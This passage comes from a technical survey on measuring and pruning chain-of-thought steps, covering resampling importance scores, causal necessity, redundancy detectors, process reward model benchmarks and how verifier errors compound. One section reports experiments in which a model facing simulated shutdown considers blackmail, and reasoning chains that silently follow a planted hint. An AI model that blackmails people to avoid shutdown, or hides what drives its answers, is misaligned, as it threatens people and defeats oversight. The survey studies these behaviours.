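A tester can also replace the whole chain with filler. Lanham and colleagues used rows of dots and found that accuracy did not improve, however many they used, so the extra computation a chain allows does not explain its benefit. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single ellipsis, citing evidence that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

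*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, accuracy falls to the level a model could reach without reasoning step by step if the chain is replaced with text that does not depend on what it said. When a model can only solve a task in sequence, with each step needing the result of the one before, its accuracy depends entirely on the content of the chain. The theorem implies much less about short factual chains, because current models can combine two or three remembered facts without writing anything.

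### Resampling everything after a step

A test that makes the solver answer immediately after each step can miss steps that matter only because of what they lead to. If a plan in step 13 leads to a calculation in step 40, the forced answer may stay wrong from step 13 through step 39. The improvement then appears at step 40, and none of it is attributed to the plan.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write a new ending instead. To measure the importance of a sentence S, they proceed as follows:

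1. Keep the chain up to and including S, have the model finish it 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Keep the chain up to the point just before S and have the model finish it 100 times from there. Each time, it writes some other sentence T in place of S.
3. Discard the continuations in which T means nearly the same as S.
4. Compare the answers from the two sets.

In symbols,

importance(S) = D<sub>KL</sub>[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

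where p(A) is the distribution of answers with S in place, p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution when the model writes something different, and D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model answers "19" in 80% of the continuations with S and "20" in the rest, but the shares are 40% and 60% without S. The importance of S is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. The number does not reveal whether S helped or hurt, so a tester also has to look at the answers.

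Step 3 is needed because a model often writes the removed sentence again. If most of the replacements repeat S, the two sets of continuations are nearly the same, and comparing them reveals little about S. A small language model measures how similar each replacement is to S by turning each sentence into a list of numbers. This method is rough and might treat "Lind was born in Turku" and "Lind was born in Stockholm" as nearly equivalent.

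The main experiment used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect chain per problem, averaging 144 sentences. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time, because the method can detect a sentence's influence only if the answer varies; every sentence would score zero on a problem that the model always gets right.

One of the problems is how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. The share of continuations that end in the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal. The model then calculates 419,430, which has 19 binary digits because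 it lies between 2<sup>18</sup> and 2<sup>19</sup>. Bogdan and colleagues list five other sentences that the model wrote at this point. Only the two that proposed converting the whole number led to the right answer. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 does not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

Across the 20 chains, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more counterfactual importance than those that recalled facts or did calculations. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. Both results make sense if a plan largely determines the calculations that follow. The answer depends on a calculation's result, but a model following the same plan will usually redo the calculation if it is removed. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same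 pattern on the same ten problems.

Resampling can give a necessary hop a low score. Suppose a solver has written that Lind directed the film and is about to find Lind's birthplace. If the tester removes "Lind was born in Turku", the solver will probably look up the birthplace again and reach the same answer. The step scores close to zero even though its content is necessary. Resampling measures how much a step affects the rest of the chain, so a low score doesn't justify deleting the step.

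None of the 2026 studies covered here repeats the original experiment exactly, but two are relevant to it. Nikankin and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity which steps would survive their deletion procedure. The importance these classifiers detected had little to do with a step's category, position or length. In *Thought Anchors*, by contrast, steps expressing plans or doubts tended to be more important. However, the two studies define importance differently. Nikankin and colleagues define it by what the model needs to keep in context, and *Thought Anchors* defines it by what changes the direction of the model's reasoning.

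*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cut chains partway through and had models regenerate the rest. The models reached the original answer again more often when it was correct than when it was wrong. Tests that use only correct chains, as Zhai and colleagues' do, may therefore find more stable answers than tests on all chains would.

Resampling a chain of 144 sentences takes about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if each continuation is as long as the part it replaces. The estimates can still be noisy, because step 3 may leave fewer than ten continuations for a sentence that the model nearly always rewrites.

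### Deleted content that comes back

Even if a tester discards replacements that closely match the removed step, the model can still restate the same idea later. In the chain about 66666, the model calculates the decimal value in sentences 19 to 32, then expresses doubt about the result and repeats the calculation almost line by line in sentences 50 to 58. If a tester removes the first calculation and the model still performs the second, the answer may stay the same even though it depends on the calculation.

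Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure this tendency as resilience. They remove a sentence, let the model continue, and find the sentence in the new text that is closest to the one removed. If the two are similar enough, they remove the new one too and resample from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds before the content stops reappearing, up to a set limit.

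They then calculate importance using only continuations in which the content never returns:

importance<sup>++</sup>(S) = D<sub>KL</sub>[p(A′ | T<sub>j</sub> ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

Here i is the position of S, and T<sub>j</sub> is the new sentence at position j. The earlier formula applies the condition only at position i.

The main results come from a decision task, not mathematics. In a simulated company, a model learns that it is about to be shut down and finds information it could use for blackmail. By the earlier measure, all types of sentence were about equally important. By the stricter measure, sentences that form a plan stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect and disappeared after one to four rounds.

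The stricter measure also has a drawback, because continuations in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways. In the binary problem, the runs that never convert the number to decimal may be mostly those in which the model settles on 20 early. The measured effect would then include both the loss of the conversion and the influence of whatever made the model settle early.

Even a perfectly accurate test that removes one sentence at a time could miss an influence spread over many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and picked 40 reasoning chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied progressively longer openings of these chains into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the openings got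 longer, and no single sentence was responsible.

### Text the model would not have written

Replacement tests usually insert sentences written by a person or another model. Macar and colleagues argue that these insertions understate how much a step can affect an answer, because the new sentence may not fit the surrounding reasoning, so the model ignores it or quickly returns to its earlier line of reasoning. They instead have the model continue from the chosen point many times, and keep a continuation that expresses the intended meaning.

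In the blackmail task and a similar one about whistleblowing, inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern changed the outcome very little on average when the sentences were handwritten, came from another model, or had been written by the same model in a different context. Sentences that the model itself generated at the point of insertion had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour entirely.

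The results on mathematics are mixed. Handwritten sentences left the model's next few lines unaffected in only 9% of cases, compared with 32% for resampled ones. Yet the resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect, 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.5 to 3.6 for the other kinds. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. The claim that handwritten sentences understate a step's effect is therefore well supported for decisions but not for mathematics, and Macar and colleagues did not test it on chains of facts from documents.

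Sampling from the solver also isn't always possible. Suppose a tester wants to know what happens when the film chain gives the wrong birthplace. If the passages state plainly that Lind was born in Turku, the solver may never write another birthplace. The tester can then run the test only by inserting a sentence that the solver would not have written.

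## Removing unsupported and superfluous steps

When a verifier flags a bad step, the rest of the chain may also need to change. Deleting a superfluous step should leave the other steps intact, because none of them relies on it. An unsupported step is harder to remove, because later steps may have used it as a premise.

A dependency graph separates the two cases. It has an arrow from each piece of evidence or step to every later step that uses it. The table lists the arrows for the film question, with the conclusion written out as a seventh step. In this version, e3, the sentence that places Turku in Finland, is missing from the context.

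| Step | Rests on | Used by | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lind directed the film. | e1 | step 7 | keep |
| 2. The film came out in 1994. | the context | nothing | delete |
| 3. Lind was born in Turku. | e2 | step 7 | keep |
| 4. Lind's birthplace was Turku. | e2 | nothing | delete |
| 5. Lind grew up speaking Swedish. | nothing | nothing | delete |
| 6. Turku is in Finland. | nothing | step 7 | repair, or reject the chain |
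| 7. The director was born in Finland. | steps 1, 3 and 6 | the answer | depends on step 6 |

Steps 5 and 6 both fail the grounding test. Deleting step 5 does no harm, but deleting step 6 leaves a gap between Turku and Finland. Repairing step 6 is better, for example by searching for the missing passage, as SAFE does. If the repair fails, step 6 and everything that depends on it have to be removed. In this case that includes the answer, so the whole chain has to be rejected.

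Deletion can also hide a mistake. Suppose the passage says that the director, Lind, was born in Turku, but the model writes that Lind was born in Stockholm, that Stockholm is in Sweden, and that Lind was therefore born in Sweden. If a program deletes only the first of these statements, the false answer stays but the error that led to it is no longer visible. Similarly, if the model writes "Lind was born in Stockholm" and then "Wait, the passage says Turku", a program that removes rechecks will delete the correction and keep the false statement unless it also removes the mistake.

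The solver can build the graph as it writes by naming its premises in the form "From Step-1 and Step-2, we know ...". *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that this format alone raised the average accuracy of two small Llama models by one to three points over four datasets. Another way is to reconstruct the graph afterwards. In *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had a language model pick the smallest set of earlier steps that justifies each step, then recheck its choice. Their pruning method considers removing only steps with exactly one predecessor and one successor. This keeps the steps where several lines of reasoning meet, but it also keeps steps 2, 4 and 5, which have no successor.

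### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

A graph shows which steps a conclusion uses, but not whether the solver could have reached it without them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this with three probabilities adapted from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Let y be the correct answer, A the solver's answer, S the original chain, and S′ a copy of S with one step replaced and everything after it rewritten. Let S̄ be another chain that led to a wrong answer. The notation do(S) means the tester supplies S instead of waiting for the solver to write it.

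Sufficiency: PS = P(A<sub>do(S)</sub> = y | A ≠ y, S̄)

Necessity: PN = P(A<sub>do(S′)</sub> ≠ y | A = y, S)

Both: PNS = P(A<sub>do(S)</sub> = y and A<sub>do(S′)</sub> ≠ y)

PS is the chance that S would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. PN is the chance that a right answer would have been lost without the step. PNS is the chance that the solver succeeds with the original chain and fails with the altered one. If the original chain always gives the right answer, the first half of that condition is certain, and the formula reduces to

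PNS = 1 − P(A = y | do(S′))

This is something a tester can estimate by sampling. The procedure takes the question, a chain, the correct answer and a threshold α:

1. Have the solver answer from the chain. If the answer is wrong, do not prune the chain.
2. Take the next step and write something different in its place.
3. Have a model complete the chain from there k times. The new text must differ in meaning from the removed step and from whatever rested on it.
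4. Have a validation model score each completed chain for coherence and logic as well as for its answer.
5. Subtract the average score from 1 to estimate the step's PNS.
6. Keep the step if the estimate is above α. Otherwise drop it, along with the steps that depend on it.

Here is an invented example from the film question, with all three evidence sentences restored, k = 10 and α = 0.5.

| Replaced step | Valid completions | Estimated PNS | Decision |
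|---|---|---|---|
| Lind directed the film. | 1 of 10 | 0.9 | keep |
| The film came out in 1994. | 10 of 10 | 0 | drop |
| Lind was born in Turku. | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | keep |
| Lind's birthplace was Turku. | 10 of 10 | 0 | drop |

The estimate is noisy when k is small. With five completions, a step whose true PNS is 0.6 would fall below the threshold of 0.5 about 32% of the time. The first check is also weak, because one right answer doesn't show that a chain always succeeds. Suppose the original chain succeeds 80% of the time and the altered one 60%. The formula gives a PNS of 0.4, but if the altered chain succeeds only when the original would, the true value is 0.2. Such overestimates would make the procedure keep some steps that it should drop.

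A necessary step can also look unnecessary if the completion brings back the removed content, as often happened in the resampling experiments. Yu and colleagues tried three ways of writing the completions, and only one of the prompts tells the model to avoid the meaning of the removed step.

A more basic problem arises when the context again includes e4, which says that Lind is Finnish-born. Without the step "Lind was born in Turku", a solver can use e4 instead, so every completion succeeds and the procedure drops the step. But e4 appears only in the discarded completions, so the pruned chain contains neither route from Lind to Finland. PNS measures necessity in behaviour, meaning whether a solver can succeed without the step, but a training chain also needs to establish its answer. As with one-pass deletion, the remedy is to test the remaining chain after each removal.

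### Shorter chains and the answer key

The table shows results for the version in which Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct wrote both the chains and the completions. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition. Yu and colleagues report length in tokens, but they count text separated by spaces, so the figures are closer to word counts.

| Dataset | Length | Steps | Accuracy |
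|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 113.8 → 26.6 | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 109.2 → 90.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 69.7% → 74.5% |
| MATH-500 | 281.8 → 169.4 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
| AIME | 531.3 → 522.7 | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% |

The reductions in length are believable, since a model of this size needs few written steps to solve grade-school problems. The gains in accuracy are harder to explain. The algorithm prunes only chains that already give the right answer, and these can at best stay right, so deletion cannot raise accuracy over the whole set. The AIME results are also evidence against deletion as the cause, because accuracy rose by almost seven points while the average chain lost only 0.2 steps.

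Access to the correct answer could easily produce gains of this kind. If the solver got five fresh attempts at every GSM8K problem it first got wrong, each attempt succeeded 20% of the time, and someone with the answer key kept any success, accuracy would rise from 90% to 96.7% without any steps being removed. This is only a possible source of the gains, because the published algorithm includes no such retries, although the abstract mentions adding missing steps. Since new questions come without an answer key, the figures apply to cleaning data, not to solving problems better.

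The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence, because the trained models had no such help during testing. Yu and colleagues trained three small reasoning models on 1,229 hand-checked chains, once in their original form and once pruned. Each cell gives accuracy in percent before training, after training on the original chains, and after training on the pruned ones.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
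|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.6 / 43.2 / 47.2 | 77.9 / 83.4 / 84.2 | 76.4 / 81.6 / 78.2 | 23.3 / 20.0 / 23.3 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 41.3 / 40.8 / 47.2 | 87.5 / 86.1 / 86.2 | 84.6 / 82.8 / 91.7 | 20.0 / 16.7 / 20.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 72.4 / 66.4 / 72.9 | 92.6 / 89.8 / 92.4 | 85.8 / 59.8 / 86.7 | 30.0 / 23.3 / 30.0 |

Training on pruned chains gave better results than training on the original chains in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and it roughly halved the number of steps the models wrote on MATH-500. The improvement over the models' scores before training is much smaller. None of the models improved on AIME 2025, and two did slightly worse on GSM8K. The advantage of pruning is therefore partly due to training on the original chains having lowered scores, most of all for Phi-4-mini on MATH-500. Two of the MATH-500 scores, 91.7% and 86.7%, are impossible for a single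 run on 500 problems, so they must come from averages or from a different number of problems.

The experiment has no control with chains shortened to the same length in some other way, so it cannot separate the benefit of choosing the right steps from the benefit of brevity.

### Cheaper signals

Estimating PNS takes a lot of computation. With ten completions per step, a 50-step chain requires 500 completions. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues) avoids sampling by measuring how each part of a chain changes the probability of the text that follows, so the number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of parts. Other methods look for signs of redundancy in the text instead of estimating causal effects.

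The simplest sign is word overlap. Wang and colleagues generate several candidates for the next step, extract the conclusion of each by splitting at words such as "so" and "thus", and compare it with all earlier conclusions. The novelty of a step with conclusion c<sub>t</sub> is

N = 1 − max<sub>j<t</sub> similarity(c<sub>t</sub>, c<sub>j</sub>)

where the similarity is based on trigrams, or runs of three consecutive items. The search discards a candidate whose novelty is no higher than a threshold, which was 0.5 for two sets of logic puzzles and 0.4 for two sets of exam questions. With Llama 3 8B, average accuracy rose from 44.3% to 48.3%, and to 49.5% when the steps also named their premises. The search also favours steps that draw on neglected earlier ones, so the gain does not come from the novelty filter alone.

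The film example shows that word overlap is a crude measure of novelty. If the trigrams are runs of three words, "Lind was born in Turku" and "Lind's birthplace was Turku" have none in common, so the second counts as new even though it repeats the first. "Lind was born in Stockholm" and "Lind was born in Turku" share two of their four distinct trigrams, which gives a novelty of exactly 0.5. If a solver wrote the Stockholm sentence and then corrected it with the Turku one, the correction would be discarded.

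*CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a dependency graph to find redundant steps. GPT-5 divides a chain into steps, labels the role of each one and finds every place where the chain states an answer. Rules then add arrows between steps, including shortcuts around repetitions, rejected attempts and checks. The program lists the paths from the question to a correct answer, from shortest to longest, and GPT-5 picks the first one from which the answer follows. Every step off this path counts as redundant. If a chain has 20 steps and the path has 8, the chain's redundancy ratio is 12/20, or 60%.

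Across 21 models from 2025 and 896 questions, the average ratio ranged from 33% for Gemini 3 Pro to 87% for Qwen3-Max. These figures depend heavily on the rule that when a check confirms an earlier step, the graph always includes a shortcut around the check, which makes confirmation redundant by definition. To test whether the shortest paths preserve the reasoning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite them without the final answer and gave them back to the original models, which reached the same answer 95.1% of the time. It is unclear how many of those answers needed the path, because the models were not also run on the question alone.

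A third approach is to train a model to recognise redundancy. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) describes PUMA, a system that decides when a solver should stop reasoning. Its detector, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, is trained to distinguish steps that make progress from steps that restate, re-derive or loop over earlier content. By default, it compares each step only with the one before.

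When PUMA's detector flags a step as redundant, PUMA has the solver give a trial answer. It normally stops the reasoning only if two flagged points in a row yield the same answer with high confidence. Across five models and five benchmarks, this reduced token use by 26.2% without lowering average accuracy. With one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 53.7% without the confidence requirement, and to 56.1% when PUMA tried for an answer after every step instead of only after redundant ones.

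| Method | What counts as redundant | Needs the correct answer? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNS | a step the solver can usually do without | yes | may drop a hop that has a substitute outside the chain |
| Word overlap | a conclusion worded like an earlier one | no | misses paraphrases and may block corrections |
| CoTJudger | a step off the shortest path to a correct answer | yes | treats every confirming check as waste |
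| PUMA's detector | a step close in meaning to the previous one | no | misses idle facts and distant repetitions |

The film's release year is new information, so word overlap and PUMA's detector should not flag it, but PNS and CoTJudger should both remove it. None of the four methods tests whether the evidence supports a step, so a program that prunes chains still needs a separate check for that.

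### Are rechecks worth keeping?

A recheck or restatement adds no premise, so it is redundant by the definition used here. It may still catch an error while the solver is working, and it may help another model that learns from the chain.

Rechecks correct few errors for the tokens they use. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined chains from eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and found every point where a model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the rechecks that followed only confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Everything after the first answer used 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. A developer might accept the extra tokens on hard problems. Deleting the rechecks from a finished, correct chain loses none of this accuracy, because the final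 answer already includes any corrections they led to.

The effect on models trained on the shortened chains is more disputed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two reasoning models on about 17,000 long chains and found that removing all the verification steps improved accuracy. Min and colleagues trained a similar model on 12,000 maths problems, with chains cut where PUMA would have stopped, and also found an improvement over full chains.

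Kang and colleagues found the opposite. They took correct chains that reached the right answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the chains after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest chains covered only 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the shortest. Models trained on the longest chains still did better. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the improvement and later corrections for 0.3. The researchers suggest that rechecks show the model several routes to the same solution.

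Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, tested whether pruning should treat rechecks differently from other steps. They made one pruning method delete more of these reflective steps and another delete fewer, while keeping the total number of deletions the same. Neither change noticeably affected the trained models. They conclude that redundancy is spread throughout long chains, so a pruner can remove many different steps as long as it keeps the main line of reasoning.

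The table compares the results. The ranges for Lyu and colleagues cover three methods of choosing which half of the steps to keep.

| Experiment | Model being trained | Chains compared | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | full; without verification | 57.7%; 62.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | full; without verification | 57.0%; 63.0% |
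| Min and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | full; cut by PUMA | 61.4%; 66.9% |
| Kang and colleagues | two ordinary chat models | cut at sixth answer; cut at first | 4.05 points lower with the shorter chains |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, long chains, tested on maths | full; half the steps | 27.1%; 23.4–28.7% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, short chains, tested on maths | full; half the steps | 67.1%; 31.2–49.0% |

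The results may conflict because the models differed before training. Zhao's and Min's models had already learned to write long chains with many rechecks, so they may have needed only to stop doing this. Kang's were ordinary chat models that answered only 8% and 35% of the problems correctly before training, and they may have gained more from seeing each solution worked through several times. None of these experiments trained both kinds of model on the same chains, so this explanation is untested.

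The evidence for pruning is also less consistent than it looks from the averages. When Zhao and colleagues removed only part of the verification, the Llama model did slightly worse than with full chains at all three settings, while the Qwen model did slightly better. It is hard to see why removing some rechecks would hurt the Llama model if removing all of them helps. Most of the gain from removing all of them came from two small sets of competition problems, where a few answers can change the score by several points, although both models improved on all five benchmarks.

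The effect of cutting a chain depends on where it is cut as well as how much of it remains. Min and colleagues trained a model on chains cut at regular intervals, a control that the PNS experiment lacked. The model's average accuracy fell from 63.0% before training to 54.1% after. Removing the reasoning itself is worse still. When Zhao and colleagues deleted all the derivation steps and kept the verification, accuracy fell to about 40%.

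Models trained on pruned chains don't always become as concise as their training data. When Lyu and colleagues removed half the steps from long chains, the trained model's answers to maths problems were still 70–81% as long as before. Other methods had clearer effects on model behaviour. In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the trained model wrote "wait" and "check" less often and "therefore" more often. *ThinkPrune* (2025), which shortens chains through reinforcement learning, reports that models sometimes skipped self-checks afterwards, which may have slightly reduced their accuracy.

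For multi-hop questions, the results on short chains may be the most relevant, because a chain of two to four hops has little repetition to remove. In the short chains used by Lyu and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the steps were reflective, compared with 30% in the long ones. When the model was trained on short chains with half their steps deleted, its accuracy on maths problems fell sharply, and the size of the fall depended on how the steps were chosen. Accuracy was 49.0% when a trained compression model chose them, but 31.2% and 33.3% with two methods based on how predictable the text was. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the scoring method hardly matters when a program deletes whole steps. On general exam questions, the same amount of pruning made almost no difference. Lyu and colleagues leave multi-hop problems to future work and suggest that these may combine the strict dependencies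 of mathematics with the flexibility of general questions.

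## How accurate verifiers are and how their errors add up over a chain

Every check described so far depends on a verifier, which can accept a bad hop (a false acceptance) or reject a good one (a false rejection). When a filter keeps a chain only if every hop passes, the verifier can make a mistake at each hop, so a small error rate per hop can add up to a large one for the whole chain.

### Scores on single steps

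*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a benchmark that tests verifiers on individual written steps. Three language models wrote 1,226 answers to 817 questions, some of them two-hop questions from MuSiQue. The answers contained 4,207 steps, and usually five people judged each one. The table shows their judgments and the best score any verifier reached at the time.

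| Label | Question for the annotators | Best verifier (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the step help to answer the question? | none; every model marked all steps relevant |
| Type | Does the step state an outside fact, draw a conclusion, or both? | 64.1 |
| Attribution | Does a Wikipedia paragraph support the step? | 88.4 for yes or no; 70.7 with "contradicted" as a third option |
| Logic | Does the step follow from the question and the earlier steps? | 77.6 |

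People also found these judgments hard. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. When scoring the verifiers, Jacovi and colleagues excluded the 18% of answers that had a step on which fewer than three annotators agreed, so the scores are probably higher than they would be if all answers were included.

The verifiers did worse on logic than on attribution, the other label that decides whether a step is correct. The prompted models scored above 85 F1 on logically correct steps but only about 33 to 47 on incorrect ones, because they accepted too many steps as correct. A specialised entailment model had the best yes-or-no attribution score but the worst logic score, 47.3. Relevance was barely testable because 98.6% of the steps were relevant, so REVEAL provides little evidence on whether verifiers can find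 superfluous steps.

Jacovi and colleagues found evidence that checking chains step by step works better than judging them whole. They asked four models for a single verdict on each whole chain, then combined the same models' verdicts on the separate steps. The combined verdicts scored higher for all four models. PaLM 2, the strongest, improved from 61.9 to 76.4 macro-F1, and GPT-3 improved from 35.6 to 71.9.

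*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) describes a newer benchmark of 2,044 steps from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and two sets of logic questions. The models that wrote the steps were given the source passages, and annotators judged whether the passages supported each step. Agreement between annotators was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa. GPT-5.4 scored 80.5 F1 on the MuSiQue steps and 82.5 on the 2WikiMultihopQA steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.1 and 80.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 53.4 and 55.1, but training it on 29,612 steps labelled by other models raised its scores to 75.7 and 79.1.

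Pham and colleagues chose test chains on which three language models had disagreed, so ordinary steps should be easier to judge. For the same reason, the share of unsupported steps in the test set (44% for MuSiQue and 49% for 2WikiMultihopQA) does not measure how often models write such steps.

### Process reward models and redundant steps

A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution. Developers use the scores as rewards in training or to choose among several solutions. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 6,216 mathematics problems with 83,456 labelled steps. They had GPT-4o insert particular kinds of error into correct solutions, including redundant steps and circular logic, where the reasoning loops back to an earlier step.

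The scores in the table combine F1 on good steps with F1 on bad ones, and random guessing scores 50.

| Error | People | 14 open process reward models, average | Four proprietary language models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| Circular logic | 81.7 | 52.9 | 62.0 |
| False statement | 84.8 | 61.5 | 72.4 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 58.1 | 68.6 |
| Rule from the wrong domain | 81.3 | 56.3 | 70.4 |
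| Confident false statement | 86.1 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Missing prerequisite | 81.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 59.5 | 65.6 |

The process reward models did no better than chance at detecting redundant steps. This is unsurprising if their training rewarded correctness, because a redundant step is usually correct. The general language models did better, but they too had trouble with circular logic and missing prerequisites. A missing prerequisite is especially hard for a hop-by-hop verifier to catch, because every written step may be fine while the hop that should connect them is absent.

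*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) retrained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 12,000 pairs of examples. The model's score for circular logic rose from 55.0 to 63.2, but its score for redundancy rose only from 49.1 to 52.5.

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test to medicine, with 86 physicians reviewing the inserted errors. GPT-5.4 scored highest among prompted models, at 75.4. Nine leading models averaged 70.4 overall, the same on chains with circular logic, and 64.5 on chains with redundant steps. Some of those chains also contained other errors, so the comparison between error types is rough.

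Training on the benchmark's own examples made a large difference. With this training, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, reached 86.6 overall and 87.5 on chains with redundant steps, so a verifier can learn to recognise redundancy of the kind it was trained on. But it caught only 53.4% of missing prerequisites, compared with 97.5% of wrong quantities.

A combined score also doesn't show whether a verifier rejects too many steps or accepts too many, so predicting how it will work as a filter requires both its rate of catching bad steps and its rate of accepting good ones. In the medical test, QwQ-32B and Meditron3-8B both had combined scores below 50. QwQ-32B caught 85.7% of bad steps but accepted only 15.9% of good ones, so it would discard most steps. Meditron3-8B caught only 9.7% of bad steps and accepted 96.4% of good ones, so it would let nearly all steps through.

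### From one hop to a whole chain

Let b be the share of hops that are bad, t the probability that the verifier accepts a good hop, and f the probability that it accepts a bad one. A hop can pass in two ways. It is good and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − b)t, or it is bad and the verifier accepts it anyway, with probability bf. Suppose for now that hops are bad independently of one another and that the verifier's errors are independent too. For a chain of n hops,

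share of chains kept = [(1 − b)t + bf]<sup>n</sup>

share of kept chains that are fully sound = [(1 − b)t / ((1 − b)t + bf)]<sup>n</sup>

The second formula uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that an accepted hop is good, then multiplies that probability over all n hops. If a verifier accepts 95% of good hops and 10% of bad ones, and 5% of hops are bad, each hop passes with probability 0.9025 + 0.005 = 0.9075. A four-hop chain passes with probability 0.9075<sup>4</sup>, or 67.8%. Of the chains that pass, (0.9025/0.9075)<sup>4</sup>, or 97.8%, are fully sound.

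| Bad hops | Length | Sound before filtering | Kept by the filter | Sound after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 hops | 81.5% | 67.8% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 10 hops | 59.9% | 37.9% | 94.6% |
| 30% | 4 hops | 24.0% | 23.3% | 83.8% |
| 30% | 10 hops | 2.8% | 2.6% | 64.3% |

Long chains become scarce because each extra hop multiplies the share of chains kept by a number below one. Part of this loss is intended, since a longer chain is more likely to contain a bad hop. The rest comes from false rejections, which remove 19% of sound chains with four hops and 40% of those with ten.

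Longer accepted chains are also more likely to be flawed, because each accepted hop could be bad. If 5% of all hops are bad, 0.55% of accepted hops are bad, and this rises to 4.3% if 30% of all hops are bad. In the last row of the table, about 282 of 10,000 chains would be sound. The filter would keep 169 of these, along with 94 flawed chains. This raises the share of sound chains from 2.8% to 64.3%, but more than a third of the kept chains are still flawed. For 95% of the kept chains to be sound, the verifier would have to accept only about 1.1% of bad hops instead of 10%.

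Retrying rejected hops as the solver writes them, as SAFE does, produces more accepted chains for the same work. If each new attempt is again bad 30% of the time, a ten-hop chain takes about 14 single-hop attempts. Writing whole chains and discarding failures takes about 38 chains, or 380 hops, for each one kept. Still, only 64.3% of the finished chains would be sound, because retrying doesn't change the risk that an accepted hop is bad.

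An acceptance rate of 10% for bad hops is also optimistic. The next table applies the formulas to ten-hop chains, using measured rates from Song et al. and Zheng et al. The inserted errors in these benchmarks differ from mistakes in factual chains, so the results only illustrate the range.

| Verifier | Accepts good / bad steps | Kept; sound after filtering, with 5% bad | Kept; sound after filtering, with 30% bad |
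|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% / 10% | 37.9%; 94.6% | 2.6%; 64.3% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on medical steps, medical test | 95.2% / 24.3% | 41.8%; 87.5% | 4.9%; 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking, PRMBench | 89.0% / 50.2% | 25.0%; 74.6% | 7.7%; 11.5% |
| The same Qwen3-8B, PRMBench | 97.8% / 75.3% | 71.3%; 67.2% | 39.2%; 5.8% |

The medical verifier caught three-quarters of the bad steps in its own field but only a quarter in mathematics. With its accuracy on PRMBench, filtering ten-hop chains would barely raise the share that are sound, whether that share starts at 59.9% or 2.8%.

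### When errors are not independent

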